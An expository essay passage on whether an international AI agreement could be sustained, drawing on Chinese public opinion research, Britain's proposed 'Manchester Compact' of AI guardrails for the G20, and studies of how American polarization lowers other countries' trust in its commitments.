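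In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of Dutch people. Few published surveys have asked people in China about an international agreement on AI. Optimism about products does not rule out support for one, since a person can like chatbots and still want limits on military AI.

Polling in China also has limits that polling elsewhere does not. Foreign organisations must work through licensed Chinese firms, and officials can reject survey questions. China was not among the 36 countries in Pew Research Center's 2026 survey of attitudes to the United States. Ipsos warns that its online panel in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Respondents may also hide their views.

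Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used a list experiment in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) to measure how much opposition respondents hide. One group sees several harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. Another group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, then about 60% agree with the sensitive one, without anyone having to admit it. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party, but the list method put support between 50% and 70%. If the government had endorsed an AI agreement, a direct poll could exaggerate public support for it in the same way.

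### How leaders answer to opinion without competitive elections

Chinese leaders cannot be voted out, but they worry about unrest. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu posted requests for help with welfare payments on the websites of 2,103 county governments. About a third of the counties replied to an ordinary request, and they were considerably more likely to reply when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. National leaders can respond too. The government dropped most of its Covid controls in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities, although the virus was already spreading widely.

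The Chinese government can also choose how much public protest over foreign policy to allow. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss compared two crises with the United States. China permitted protests in 1999, after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss argued that permitting protests makes it politically riskier for Chinese leaders to back down and so shows foreign governments their resolve, while preventing protests leaves room for a deal. The effect is similar to the one Putnam described, in which a small win-set strengthens a negotiator, but Chinese leaders have some control over the size of their win-set.

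China's leaders could probably secure public acceptance of most AI agreements they wanted. Public opposition would be most likely if an agreement looked humiliating, for example by admitting American inspectors while American chip controls stayed in place. Resistance would be more likely to come from the armed forces, ministries and companies than from the public, and outsiders can seldom observe it there. China has had no limit on presidential terms since 2018, so an agreement might face fewer changes of leader there than in Washington. But China also has no opposition party or independent court that could object if Xi Jinping changed his mind about an agreement.

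### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to adopt as a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
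- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

These mostly describe the conduct of developers, so a government that joined would have to make its own companies comply, by law or by persuasion. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The published outline does not limit computing power, set penalties, or provide for countries to inspect one another. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

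The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. The compact would be a political commitment unless Britain proposes something more formal. Parliament would have no 21-day review, and any member's next government could ignore the compact. It would also need Trump's agreement. In September, the White House was planning to press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The compact might get round this objection by relying on existing national institutes for the checks.

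Britain will also seek an international agreement on common safeguards before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). By contrast, the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment after Congress had passed a domestic law. British ministers avoid binding their companies before companies elsewhere are bound, but they will have no domestic AI law in place if the G20 cannot agree.

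Two things favour the compact within Britain. A Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, and Labour governments have kept it. Burnham praised Sunak for it in front of the MPs. A cyberattack has also made the danger more concrete for voters. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) describes the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, after which the AI minister advised people to open a second bank account. Burnham suspects that the attackers used AI. He is due to host the G20 in Manchester in November 2027, about 14 months before the next American president takes office.

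### How other governments discount American promises

A government that expects the United States to reverse course has reason to offer less. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick, 2022) reports an online experiment that tested whether polarization creates that expectation, conducted with about 2,000 British adults in October 2018. One group read nothing about American politics, another read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, and a third read that they increasingly dislike each other. Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on seven-point scales.

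Reading about policy disagreement lowered respondents' support for partnering with the United States in future agreements by 0.18 points and their belief in its reliability as a future partner by 0.22 points. These respondents were also seven percentage points more likely to doubt its reliability. Reading about mutual dislike had no clear effect. People worried that policy might change with the president.

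Neither text clearly changed people's confidence that the United States would defend Britain or keep its existing commitments. Myrick concluded that polarization hurts future agreements more than current ones. That difference is less certain than it sounds, because confidence that America would defend Britain fell by an estimated 0.13 points, not much less than the 0.18 for future agreements. If Myrick is right, polarization would hurt an AI agreement more than existing ones, since it would be new.

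The effects were small, but the treatment was only a few sentences, and most people in the group that read nothing already thought the United States unreliable. Officials matter more than the public here. In *Featured Graduate Student Research*, Myrick described a parallel survey of 150 British MPs. Those who had read about polarization were ten percentage points more likely to be unsure what American foreign policy would look like in a decade, but in so small a sample, that gap could easily be due to chance.

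Both surveys took place in a friendly country. Rivals are the harder case for an AI agreement, and the evidence on them concerns aggression rather than bargaining. In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang (2024) found no robust evidence that polarization emboldens adversaries. They tested, among other things, whether adversaries became more hostile after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. China might still demand more from a divided United States before signing an agreement, even if it behaves no more aggressively.

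Trust in the United States has fallen a long way since 2022, and fewer people call the country a reliable partner (Wike, Silver and colleagues, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, 2026). According to Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026), the share fell from 83% to 35% in Canada, from 76% to 59% in Japan, and by more than 40 points in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. These falls cannot be attributed to polarization alone, since Trump's tariffs and his talk of annexing Canada happened in the same years.

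The high figures for 2022 came only two years after Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect, so allied publics had evidently not given up on the United States. Their trust seems to depend heavily on who is president. But Webley-Brown and Sukin find that polarization lowers trust whichever party governs, according to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, which suggests that a friendlier president would not restore it completely.

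An invented example shows how this kind of doubt changes a negotiation. Suppose China would lose 9 units at the start by accepting a limit on AI, and would gain 6 units from American restraint in each presidential term. Over two terms, it would gain 12 units, more than it lost. If China thinks the agreement has an 85% chance of surviving the next election, it expects to gain 6 + 0.85 × 6 = 11.1 units and should still sign. If it puts the chance at 46%, it expects to gain about 8.8 units and should refuse. The survival formula used for past American exits gives these chances if a president from the other party would withdraw 25% or 90% of the time, respectively.

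If China instead gave up 4.5 units in the first term and another 4.5 only if the United States stayed in, it would come out ahead whatever it thought of American elections. Advance notice of training runs can be split this way because either country can stop giving it, but surrendering chips or revealing the location of secret facilities cannot. Iran made concessions like these in 2015 and early 2016, when it shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete before the United States lifted sanctions. It could later enrich more uranium, but it had already made these concessions when Trump restored the sanctions in 2018.
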